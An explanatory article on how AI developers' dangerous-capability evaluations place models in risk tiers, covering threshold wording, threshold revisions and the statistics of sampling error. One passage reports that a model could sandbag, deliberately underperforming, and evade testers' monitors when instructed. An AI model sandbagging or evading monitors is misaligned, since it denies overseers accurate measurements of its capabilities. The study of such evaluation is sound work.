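# Whether dangerous capability evaluations can tell one AI risk tier from the next

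## What it means to place a model in a risk tier

A risk tier is a level of danger in a scheme that an AI developer or regulator uses to decide how carefully to handle a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three leading developers, each publish such a scheme. They test new models for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. They then assign each model to a tier and apply that tier's safeguards. Anthropic published the first version of its scheme in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by an AI governance research organisation, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Lawmakers in California, New York and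 the European Union have since built on frameworks of this kind.

A risk-tier scheme has four parts. A capability threshold describes in writing what a model must be able to do to enter a tier. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. After reading the results, people at the company decide which tier the model belongs in, and this decision is the placement. The safeguards are the measures the company must then take, such as filtering dangerous answers, limiting who may use the model, or guarding its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run).

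Misplacing a model means putting it in a higher or lower tier than its true capability warrants, and either error does harm. If the tier is too low, the public is exposed to a dangerous model with weak protections. If it is too high, the developer maintains protections it does not need, and these block some of users' legitimate work. Protections can also be burdensome to run. In August 2026, OpenAI suspected that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the company's top tier for cyberattack capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used by the monitored work. A significant number of Astra research jobs stood idle until engineers moved them to more secure systems.

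### The schemes in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the simplest tiers. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical model opens a new route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model gets a separate rating in each category, so it can be Critical in one and High in another.

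A High model needs safeguards before release, whereas a Critical model needs them while it is still in development. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for a Critical model, and it committed to halt further development of any such model until it had. An earlier version of the framework also had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI dropped because they played no part in its operations. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again, but the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with its 17 November models, still used the High and Critical tiers.

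Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) lists four thresholds instead of a series of tiers for each category. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known ("non-novel") weapons, and the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. The third threshold covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could carry out damaging sabotage. The fourth covers automated research, though Anthropic currently assesses only the automation of AI research. The list has no threshold for cyberattacks.

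For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans and, in a separate column, what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it does not promise to do alone. Its own plans for the two weapons thresholds are similar. At the lower one it keeps its current protections, and at the higher one it applies protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. Putting a model in the wrong one of these two tiers would therefore change less at Anthropic than confusing High with Critical would at OpenAI.

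Older documents use the term "AI Safety Level" (ASL), which Anthropic once applied to both models and safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic narrowed the term to safeguards, and it now uses the term only for the protections it maintains for existing models, so "ASL-3" refers to a set of current protections. Anthropic no longer defines in advance an ASL that future models will require.

Google DeepMind's scheme is based on critical capability levels, which *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if no one mitigates it. They include levels for harmful manipulation and for the acceleration of AI research. Before launching a model that reaches one, the company conducts a safety case review, a detailed analysis meant to show that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. For advanced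 AI research capabilities, it also does this before large-scale internal use. Version 3.1, of April 2026, added lower "tracked capability levels" in some domains to catch less extreme risks sooner, a year after OpenAI removed two tiers from its own scheme.

### The kinds of evidence

Developers use several kinds of evidence, which vary widely in cost and in how closely they resemble the harm being assessed. The cheapest is a question set, in which testers give the model written questions and grade its answers. OpenAI's biology questions, written by specialists, cover five stages from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include topics such as how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong.

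In an agent task, the model gets a computer, some tools and a goal, and the tester checks whether it reached the goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test built from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The task was to turn the flaws into working attacks.

In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model without a fixed list of test items, follow up whatever looks promising and judge what they find. Trials with human participants measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with a stated alternative, such as internet search. Researchers typically assign volunteers at random to each condition and compare how they do. These trials come closest to measuring what a threshold about helping novices describes, but they are slow, and a newer model may be out before the results are in.

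Staff surveys and usage data come from inside the company. In surveys, researchers report how much faster they work with the model, while usage data record which tasks people give it and how often it succeeds. Both matter most for automated research, where OpenAI's High threshold is defined by comparing the model to a capable engineering assistant for every researcher in the company. A question set provides little evidence of whether a model meets that threshold.

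At OpenAI and Anthropic, people judge which risk tier a model belongs in rather than relying on a test score alone. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and sets in advance the score at which a model may have crossed a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can find that the model has crossed, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive" such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. The group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report every three to six months. The report discusses whether the company's models have crossed the thresholds.

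### Telling one tier from the next

The resolution of an evaluation is the smallest difference in capability that it can reliably detect. The V8 test has 20 items with one attempt at each, so scores can only move in steps of five percentage points, and chance makes the smallest reliable difference a good deal larger. Resolution also varies along the scale. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an earlier test of the ability to write attacks for known flaws. A test on which models score that high is saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish them from each other or from a much stronger model.

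How precise an evaluation must be depends on what the developer wants to know. To find out whether a model is dangerous at all, the developer compares what people can do with it to what they could do without it. OpenAI's baseline for High capability in biology, for example, is the tools available in 2021. A fairly coarse test may be enough for this comparison if the model adds a lot. Choosing between one tier and the next requires comparing two dangerous models, and both may get top marks on the tests that answered the first question.

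Neighbouring tiers also do not always lie on one scale. OpenAI's High threshold in biology covers helping novices make known agents. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can help experts make new agents, or if it can run the whole process through laboratory equipment without a person. Better answers to a novice's questions are weak evidence that a model can do either, which is presumably why OpenAI lists separate evaluations for the two thresholds. Placing a model in such a scheme takes a series of yes-or-no decisions, each with its own tests, whose resolution matters most near the boundary in question.

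The distinctions between models can be fine. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol together in November. It rated both Critical for cyberattack and High for biology, but only Astra reached High for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

### Why ruling out is harder than ruling in

Ruling a model in means showing that it has crossed a threshold, and ruling it out means showing that it has not. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability for the original Astra. It tightened its controls at once, without waiting to settle the tier. On 1 September, OpenAI ruled the model in. By then, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on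 the host computer. It had done something similar with a hardened operating system.

A success like that is evidence of ability however the tester obtained it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may have written a poor prompt, left out a useful tool or stopped too early. To conclude that the model lacks the ability, the tester has to exclude the other explanations for all the users whom the threshold covers, some of whom will try methods that nobody has thought of yet. OpenAI therefore treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model may also sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse in a test than it could. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade their monitors, but it was acting under instruction, so the result is not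 evidence that it sandbags unprompted.

A safety margin helps as long as models are far from the threshold. Anthropic at first wanted a buffer of sixfold further scaling between the models it tested and the level of concern. In October 2024 it dropped the figure because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be, and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough away. That case weakens as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It still published an analysis of the model's potential for sabotage, much as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

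Ruling a model into a tier loses its advantage when the threshold describes a trend. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, depends partly on the overall pace of AI progress, which no single feat by a model can establish.

### What can blur a boundary

A careful tester can still be unsure which side of a boundary a model is on because of vague wording in the tier definitions, sampling error, the elicitation gap, or the difficulty of inferring real harm from a test score.

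Vague wording in a threshold causes problems even before testing begins. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack refers to "many" hardened systems. The expert assessments that OpenAI described for Astra involved a browser and an operating system, which a stricter reader might not have counted as "many". Anthropic revised its automated research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning difficult to turn into something one can check.

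Sampling error arises because a test contains only some of the possible tasks, and because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If a model can solve half of all tasks of a certain kind and tries 20 of them, drawn at random, once each, it will solve from 6 to 14 of them about 95% of the time. A threshold score of 60%, or 12 tasks, falls inside that range.

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it could do with better prompting, tools, training or computing budget. OpenAI tries to narrow this gap by testing versions of its models that almost never refuse, at their strongest settings and with the best supporting software available. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy, it found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, although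 it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

Even with clear wording, a large sample and perfect elicitation, evaluators would still have to infer from a model's score how much harm it could cause. A model that correctly answers questions about laboratory problems may still be of little use to a novice, who also needs materials, practical skill and enough time to work unnoticed. Cybersecurity requires less inference because testers can have a model attack real software in isolation and see whether it gets in. No one can run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so placing a model in a biological risk tier always relies partly on inference.

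## How threshold wording becomes something a test can measure

To test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, evaluators have to turn the threshold's wording into a task, choose who will attempt it, and decide what result would count. For the lower of its two weapons thresholds, Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make or obtain a weapon and use it. Two careful teams could get the same numbers from the same trial of a model and still disagree about whether it fits that description.

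### What "significantly help" leaves open

The phrase leaves a tester to decide who receives the help, what they would have used instead, which part of the work the help covers, how much it must improve their performance, and how likely they must be to succeed.

Anthropic partly specifies who receives the help. Its lower threshold covers individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate STEM degree. That includes both a biology graduate with some lab experience and a mathematics graduate with none, though the same model might help the biologist a great deal and the mathematician hardly at all. It also includes a group of five graduates with different skills, who might manage together what none of them could do alone. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic *relevant* technical background, which presumably excludes the mathematician.

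The lower threshold does not specify what to compare the model with. Suppose volunteers complete a laboratory task 10% of the time with internet search, 18% of the time with an older AI model that anyone can download, and 20% of the time with the new model. The new model adds ten percentage points over search but only two over the older model. The ten-point figure is the relevant one for deciding whether AI has made the world more dangerous, while the two-point figure is closer to what matters for deciding whether to release the new model.

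Making and using a weapon takes many steps, and a trial usually covers only some of them. Suppose for simplicity that there are three steps, that a novice has a 10% chance of succeeding at each, and that success at one does not affect the others. The chance of finishing is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. A model that doubles the chance at one step raises the total to 2 in 1,000, and one that doubles it at all three raises it to 8 in 1,000. If one step needs a material that the novice cannot get even with the model's advice, the chance of finishing is zero. A trial of a single step could give the same result in all three cases.

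### One trial, several readings

It is harder to define how much help is enough and how likely success has to be. In a hypothetical trial, 100 volunteers attempt a laboratory task related to weapons work, 50 with internet search alone and 50 with both search and the model. Five people succeed with search alone and ten succeed with the model, so the success rate rises from 10% to 20%.

A tester who thinks in ratios would report that the model doubled the success rate, which sounds like a large effect. Another might report a gain of ten percentage points and add that 80% of the people with the model still failed. A statistician would report no statistically significant effect, because if the model made no difference, randomly dividing these volunteers into two groups would still produce a gap at least this wide about 26% of the time. A fourth tester might care only whether an attacker is more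 likely than not to succeed, and a 20% success rate is well short of that.

Ratios and percentage points differ most when success is rare, as it presumably is for novices who try to make weapons. In the three-step example, a model that helps with every step raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.8%, which is an eightfold increase but a gain of only 0.7 percentage points. That would mean about 70 more successes if 10,000 people tried, but most likely none if ten did. Whether the help is significant therefore depends partly on how many people will try, which no test of the model can measure. OpenAI describes the danger behind its High threshold as a rise in the likelihood and frequency of terrorist attacks, so the number of attempts matters on its reading.

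### Vagueness and measurement error

Suppose the testers repeat the trial with ten times as many volunteers and the success rates stay the same, at 50 out of 500 and 100 out of 500. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was -4 to 24 points in the small trial, and is about 6 to 14 points in the large one. The statistician now agrees that the model had an effect, but the testers have no new reason to change their minds about whether a doubling or a ten-point gain is enough.

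Measurement error and vagueness both widen the undecided band, the range of scores around a threshold within which a result does not settle the tier. Measurement error is uncertainty about what the model does, and testers can reduce it with more volunteers, repeated runs and better-designed tasks. Vagueness is uncertainty about what the threshold requires, and it stays the same until someone decides what the words mean. Even if testers knew a model's success rate exactly, there would still be a range of scores over which reasonable readers of the policy disagree about the tier.

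A trial can be unclear because it is too small or because nobody has decided how large an effect would count, and the two problems are easy to confuse. A developer whose small trial comes out unclear can reasonably ask for a larger one, but if the effect size is still undecided, the larger trial may cost ten times as much without settling the model's tier.

### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

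Anthropic words its higher threshold more precisely than its lower one. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. The policy's footnotes specify much of what the lower threshold leaves open. The user is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic, and the work covers designing the agent, checking that it works and spreading it.

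This wording also gives some idea of how much help is enough, because the model has to do for the team what hiring the specialist would have done. It doesn't specify the chance of success, though, and a team that hired such a specialist might succeed one time in three or one time in a hundred. Anthropic published a rough estimate elsewhere, putting the odds that any one attempt would produce something much worse than COVID-19 at between 1% and 10%, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's August report. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that the odds should depend on how much help the AI gives. A model could make a team ten times as likely to succeed, from 1% to 10%, and the odds would still fall within Anthropic's range.

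Like OpenAI's two tiers in biology, these thresholds differ in who gets the help, whether the weapon already exists, and what kind of help the model gives, so they are not two points on one scale. The lower one concerns the many people with some technical training, who need someone to explain known procedures and tell them what went wrong. The higher one concerns a few well-funded teams that already know the procedures but lack the judgement of a rare expert. A model that could design viral proteins very well but explain nothing might be valuable to the team of PhDs and useless to the graduate. The reverse would be true of a model that could explain every published method clearly but produce no original ideas.

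Anthropic's tests follow this division. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a model it released in May 2026, Anthropic assigned three kinds of automated test to known weapons and two to new ones.

### How the higher threshold changed

The higher threshold dates from March 2025, when it also covered nuclear and radiological weapons. At the time, Anthropic asked whether a model could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states with expert teams. Its examples were designing new weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes, and dramatically lowering technical barriers.

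In February 2026, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the higher threshold and replaced the state programmes with "threat actors", giving moderately resourced teams with expert backing as an example. It also changed "substantially uplift" to "significantly help", the phrase used in the lower threshold, and set the minimum harm at damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The current wording, about substituting for scarce experts, took effect on 26 May.

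A model that only made an expert team work twice as fast would arguably have crossed the threshold under the 2025 wording, because faster work was one of Anthropic's examples. Under the February wording, the answer depended on what "significantly" meant. Under the current wording, the model would cross only if the time it saved amounted to replacing a specialist the team could not otherwise recruit.

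Anthropic said it made the May change "to better track the threat model of concern". The Opus 4.8 system card called the change a clarification and said that Anthropic's earlier arguments for why a model had not crossed the threshold would also hold under the new wording. Mowshowitz's review of that card, *Claude Opus 4.8*, called the change a weakening and the new threshold strictly harder to cross. "Strictly" is slightly too strong, because the minimum scale of harm came down. A model that could stand in for a specialist on a weapon about as bad as COVID-19 would cross the threshold now but would not have in February.

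Mowshowitz, however, has the stronger argument about the kind of help. In April, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model than Opus 4.8, was below the threshold, citing the model's limits in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses. These limits are good reasons to think that a model cannot replace a world-leading specialist, but weaker reasons to think that it cannot significantly help a team whose own experts can supply the judgement it lacks. Anthropic acknowledged that it was uncertain how much Opus 4.8 might speed up the work of people who already have the expertise. That uncertainty was directly relevant to the February wording but matters much less under the current wording.

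Mowshowitz also doubts that the new wording describes the right danger. A well-funded state programme might succeed with second-tier virologists, and a model that helped with only part of the work might be enough. The May revision made the threshold clearer about one route to a weapon but left out other routes.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind word theirs

The table compares OpenAI's wording for biology with Anthropic's.

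| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with | Work covered | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower | People with basic technical training | Not stated | Making or obtaining a known weapon and using it | "Significantly help" |
| Anthropic, higher | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | A world with only 2023's best AI models | Designing a new agent through to spreading it | As much as a world-leading specialist |
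| OpenAI, High | Novices with relevant basic training | Unlimited use of 2021 tools | Creating a known threat | "Meaningful", and enough to enable them |
| OpenAI, Critical, with an expert | An expert | Not stated | Developing a highly dangerous new threat | Enough to enable the expert |
| OpenAI, Critical, automated | Nobody | Not needed | The full engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or new agent | All of it, without human intervention |

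The word "enable" in OpenAI's wording can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, a model enables someone only if they could not have succeeded without it. In the imaginary trial, five volunteers succeeded with internet search alone, so the task was already possible for some novices, and a strict reader could say that the model made it easier without enabling it. A looser reader would say that the model enabled the extra five successes.

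OpenAI's automated route is the easiest to turn into a test. In principle, a tester could connect the model to laboratory equipment, ask it to make a harmless stand-in, and see whether it finished without help. But OpenAI does not specify how often the model has to succeed, so it is unclear whether a model that completes the cycle only once in 20 attempts would meet the threshold. None of the other wordings in the table specifies a success rate either.

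According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the company's April 2026 framework, the new tracked level and the older critical level for weapons are nearly the same. Both cover models that could enable people with low to medium resources to pose a material risk of an attack, but the resulting harm would be "significant" at the tracked level and "severe" at the critical level.

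These two levels lie on a single scale of harm, but an evaluation measures what a model can do. If a model can guide someone through making a toxin, the number of deaths depends heavily on how much they make and where they release it. To tell the levels apart, a tester would also have to judge which agents such people would choose and how they would use them.

### From wording to pass marks

Developers set numerical marks for individual tests. In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic listed what it calls benchmarks of notable capability. On two long agent tasks about acquiring, designing and synthesising a virus, the mark was a score above 0.80. Opus 4.8 scored 0.77 on one and 0.89 on the other, so it met the mark on only one of two tasks meant to test for the same kind of danger. On a set of virology questions with images, the mark was 0.221, the average expert score.

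One test for the threshold on new weapons asked the model to predict how RNA sequences would function and to design better ones. Anthropic compared the model with 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, whom the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had tested since 2018. It set one mark at the 75th percentile of their scores and another at the highest score.

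These marks define exactly when a model passes a test, but they do not settle what the thresholds mean. The phrase "significantly help" does not imply a mark of 0.80 rather than 0.70 or 0.90. The best of 57 candidates on a two-to-three-hour task is also not obviously one of the few hundred specialists who could guide a weapons project from start to finish. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it describes the RNA test as an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient". Someone still has to judge whether a set of passes and failures amounts to significant help or to a substitute for an expert.

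Some of the gap comes from what developers choose not to test. OpenAI's biological category also includes chemical weapons, but the company prioritises biological evaluations and uses their results as indicators for both. A model that was much better at chemistry than at biology could therefore be placed in too low a tier, even if its biology results were accurate.

### The case for numbers, and for leaving room

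Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley (2026) examined several companies' cyberattack thresholds in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* and pressed developers to be more precise. They objected to undefined qualifiers such as "meaningful" and "significant", which can shift in meaning as models improve. They found that many frameworks lacked clear baselines, and argued that comparing each new model with earlier AI systems lets small increases add up to a danger that nobody would have accepted in one step. They also criticized developers for often leaving unclear whether they are assessing the model alone or the model in the hands of a particular kind of user.

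This criticism applies less to the biological thresholds than to the cyberattack ones. Most of the biological thresholds name the user, and two fix the comparison at a particular year, so the standard does not change each time a better model appears. But they are just as vague about how much help counts.

Some thresholds are numerical. Jackson and colleagues point to Magic, an AI coding company that set its cyberattack threshold at a tenfold reduction in certain costs for an expert attacker. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework suggested that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyberattack tasks. OpenAI later dropped that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. A similar rule for success rates would put the imaginary trial, in which the rate rose from 10% to 20%, exactly at the threshold. The testers would then be arguing about whether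 the true ratio was slightly above or below two, which a larger trial can settle.

Jackson and colleagues would replace yes-or-no thresholds with probability estimates that researchers update as evidence arrives. This would show how uncertain a model's placement in a risk tier is. But safeguards are often either in place or not, so a developer would still have to choose the probability at which to switch them on.

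Anthropic replies that nobody yet knows enough to be so specific. When it dropped fixed tests from its policy in October 2024, it argued that they "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative", and that its most accurate tests changed too often to be worth approving in advance. In its current policy, it says it cannot give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, but hopes to become more specific over time. It concedes that without this detail, developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would like outside bodies to judge whether their arguments are adequate.

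Loose wording also matters less where the safeguards are already in place. Anthropic applies its weapons protections to Opus 4.8 and considers them sufficient for the lower threshold. In such cases it may spend less effort on showing whether a model has crossed that threshold, because the answer would change little.

The reply supports flexible tests better than it supports vague thresholds. A developer could commit to a specific user, baseline, effect size and chance of success, and still change its tests when better ones became available. Anthropic's May revision partly did this by specifying the team, the baseline and the number of specialists. But a threshold with a definite number can still change. Anthropic has kept revising its threshold for automated research, which is a doubling of the pace of progress.

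### Rewriting a threshold as models approach it

Developers who can revise their thresholds as knowledge changes can also revise them because a model is about to cross one. Mowshowitz takes such policies seriously but no longer literally. He would expect a developer to change or otherwise ignore a threshold if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it technically had not. He thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions about which models to release have looked good so far.

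Mowshowitz worries about thresholds losing their original purpose. They began as commitments that "if this happens, we will do that", which a company made before it knew how hard they would be to keep. A company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why its threshold should not apply. Mowshowitz wants a much higher bar for changing thresholds, especially when a decision is pending, but he does not want them to be permanent, since a company that could never loosen a rule would have good reason never to write a strict one. He also thinks companies should sometimes honour a threshold they have come to think is wrong, and accept the consequences.

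OpenAI's recent record is some evidence against the worry. The company was already rewriting its framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), when it had to decide Astra's cyberattack tier. OpenAI could have waited for the new text, but it applied the existing one and accepted the stronger safeguards this required.

The evidence from Anthropic is harder to interpret. Anthropic changed its higher weapons threshold while it was already having to argue, model by model, that its systems had not crossed it. The change did not move any model out of a tier, and Mowshowitz understands that Opus 4.8 does not fall between the old wording and the new. If a model ever did, he would want Anthropic to say so explicitly. Anthropic has given an assurance that its old arguments still hold. If the new wording is mostly harder to meet, a model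 that had not crossed the old threshold will usually not have crossed the new one either. But the assurance does not cover a later model that crosses the old threshold but not the new one, and readers would find out about such a model only if Anthropic assessed it against both.

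## Sampling error: how many trials it takes to separate two tiers

Even when a threshold is set at a definite success rate, sampling error can put a model on the wrong side of it. Error bars show how large this effect is, but many testers leave them out. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on statistical software for comparing models, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

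### Testing a score against a threshold rate

Suppose a tester gives a model n tasks and the model succeeds at k of them. The threshold is a true success rate of p₀, where the true rate is the share of tasks the model would solve if the tester could try every task of that kind. To rule the model out, the tester assumes that its true rate is exactly p₀ and calculates how often such a model would score k or lower:

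P(k or fewer successes) = Σ C(n, i) × p₀ⁱ × (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tasks out of n. If the probability is 5% or less, the tester concludes that the true rate is below p₀. To rule the model in, the tester makes the same assumption and calculates the probability of k or more successes. Both are exact one-sided binomial tests. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) uses such a test to define when a tester may claim that a model lacks a capability.

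On a 20-task evaluation with a threshold of 20%, a model exactly at the threshold would solve no tasks 1.2% of the time and at most one task 6.9% of the time, so only a score of zero is low enough to place a model below the threshold. The same model would solve seven or more tasks 8.7% of the time and eight or more 3.2% of the time, so a model needs at least eight successes to be placed above it. Any score from one to seven, or 5% to 35%, leaves the tier undecided.

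### When a model never succeeds

The calculation is simpler when the model fails every task. A model with a true success rate of p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the true rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n. The bound is about 14% after 20 straight failures and about 5% after 60. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 straight failures.

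Even a 1% success rate gives someone who can try 299 times a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Trying again is much easier when the task is to break into a computer than when it is weeks of laboratory work. A sensible threshold rate therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker can make.

Ruling out a success rate of 1% or higher with 299 trials also requires the model to fail every trial. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would succeed at least once about 78% of the time, so the tester usually couldn't clear it. A test that allows one success needs 473 trials to give the same confidence.

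The number of trials needed soon becomes impractical for rarer events. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considered a test of 520 harmful requests, the size of a public set called AdvBench. Suppose the tester wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to one request in 1,000 or one in 2,000. If all 520 answers are harmless, the odds in favour of the higher rate fall by only 23%. Kaur used this kind of calculation to check eight sets of safety tests and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

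Kaur also shows that a tester can get more evidence from each trial by using a test that better separates dangerous models from safe ones. If a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign gives about as much evidence as 4,400 harmless answers in the one-in-1,000 example. This is a good reason to prefer skilled red-teaming to longer question sets. But the tester has to know both success rates, and the rate for dangerous models is hard to estimate without having some to practise on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests are in general not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

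### Telling 20% from 30%

A test that rarely makes false claims can still be of little use if it leaves most models unclassified. A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. In the 20-task test, a model with a true success rate of 30% would get the eight successes needed to conclude that its rate is above 20% only about 23% of the time.

For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the usual approximation for the number of trials is

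n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₁ is the model's true rate. The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate and the 0.842 from the 80% power. With p₀ = 0.2 and p₁ = 0.3, the formula gives about 109 trials. The exact test needs a few more because successes come in whole numbers. The gap between the two rates enters as a square, so small gaps are expensive. Telling 20% from 25% takes about 418 trials.

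These figures assume the threshold is a fixed number. If it is an improvement over a baseline, such as how well people do with internet search alone, the tester has to measure the baseline too. Telling 20% from 30% then takes about 231 people in each group, or 462 in all.

Comparing two models takes fewer trials if both attempt the same tasks. Some tasks are hard for every model, and subtracting one model's result from the other's on each task removes much of that shared variation. Even with this method, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide written at Anthropic on statistics for model tests, estimates that detecting a three-point difference between two models takes about 969 questions, under assumptions Miller considers reasonable.

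### The undecided band and the gap between thresholds

The standard error of a score measures how much the score typically varies from sample to sample. For n independent tasks that a model either passes or fails, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the model's true success rate. At a true rate of 50% on 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points. To place a model above or below a threshold with one-sided 95% confidence, a tester needs a score at least 1.645 standard errors from it, which is about 8 points here. An exact binomial test gives a similar margin. With a threshold of 50%, at least 59 successes place the model above it, 41 or fewer place it below, and 42 to 58 leave the result undecided.

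Some published results are close enough to their marks for sampling error to matter. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 0.77 and 0.89 on the two virus tasks, where the mark was 0.80. If each score had come from 100 independent pass-or-fail trials, the standard error at the mark would have been 0.04, and any score between about 0.73 and 0.87 would have been inconclusive. That range includes the 0.77, but the 0.89 would have been clearly above the mark.

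A tester can place a model in the tier between two thresholds only if its score is at least 1.645 standard errors above the lower threshold and at least 1.645 below the upper one. The thresholds must therefore be at least 3.29 standard errors apart, which is about 16.4 percentage points with 100 tasks and scores near 50%.

At exactly that gap, however, only a score at the midpoint qualifies, and even a model whose true rate is at the midpoint would seldom get that score. For such a model to qualify 80% of the time, the gap has to be about 5.9 standard errors. The table covers tests of several sizes and uses the standard error at a true rate of 50%, where it is largest.

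| Independent tasks | Standard error (points) | Undecided on each side of a threshold | Smallest gap at which any score can qualify | Gap needed to place a midpoint model 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 | 18.4 | 36.8 | 65.4 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 8.2 | 16.4 | 29.3 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 9.3 |

Halving the undecided band takes four times as many tasks. This is practical for multiple-choice questions but much less so for agent tasks that specialists have to build by hand. Some tiers, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's in biology, do not lie on one scale, so the gap between their thresholds has no meaning and only the calculation for a single boundary applies.

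The standard-error formula is unreliable for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, point out that it gives a standard error of zero when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. In their simulations with 100 tasks, 95% error bars contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend Wilson intervals, which adjust for small samples, or Bayesian ones. They consider exact intervals wider than necessary, but the difference is small when a model never succeeds. After 20 failures with no successes, a Bayesian method that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely gives an upper bound of 13.3%, compared with 13.9% from the exact method.

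### What makes the band wider

All these figures assume that each task is independent evidence. Tasks often come in groups, such as several questions about one laboratory procedure or several flaws in one program, and a model that understands one item in a group will probably do well on the others. Miller calculated the effect for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the grouping roughly tripled the standard error, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

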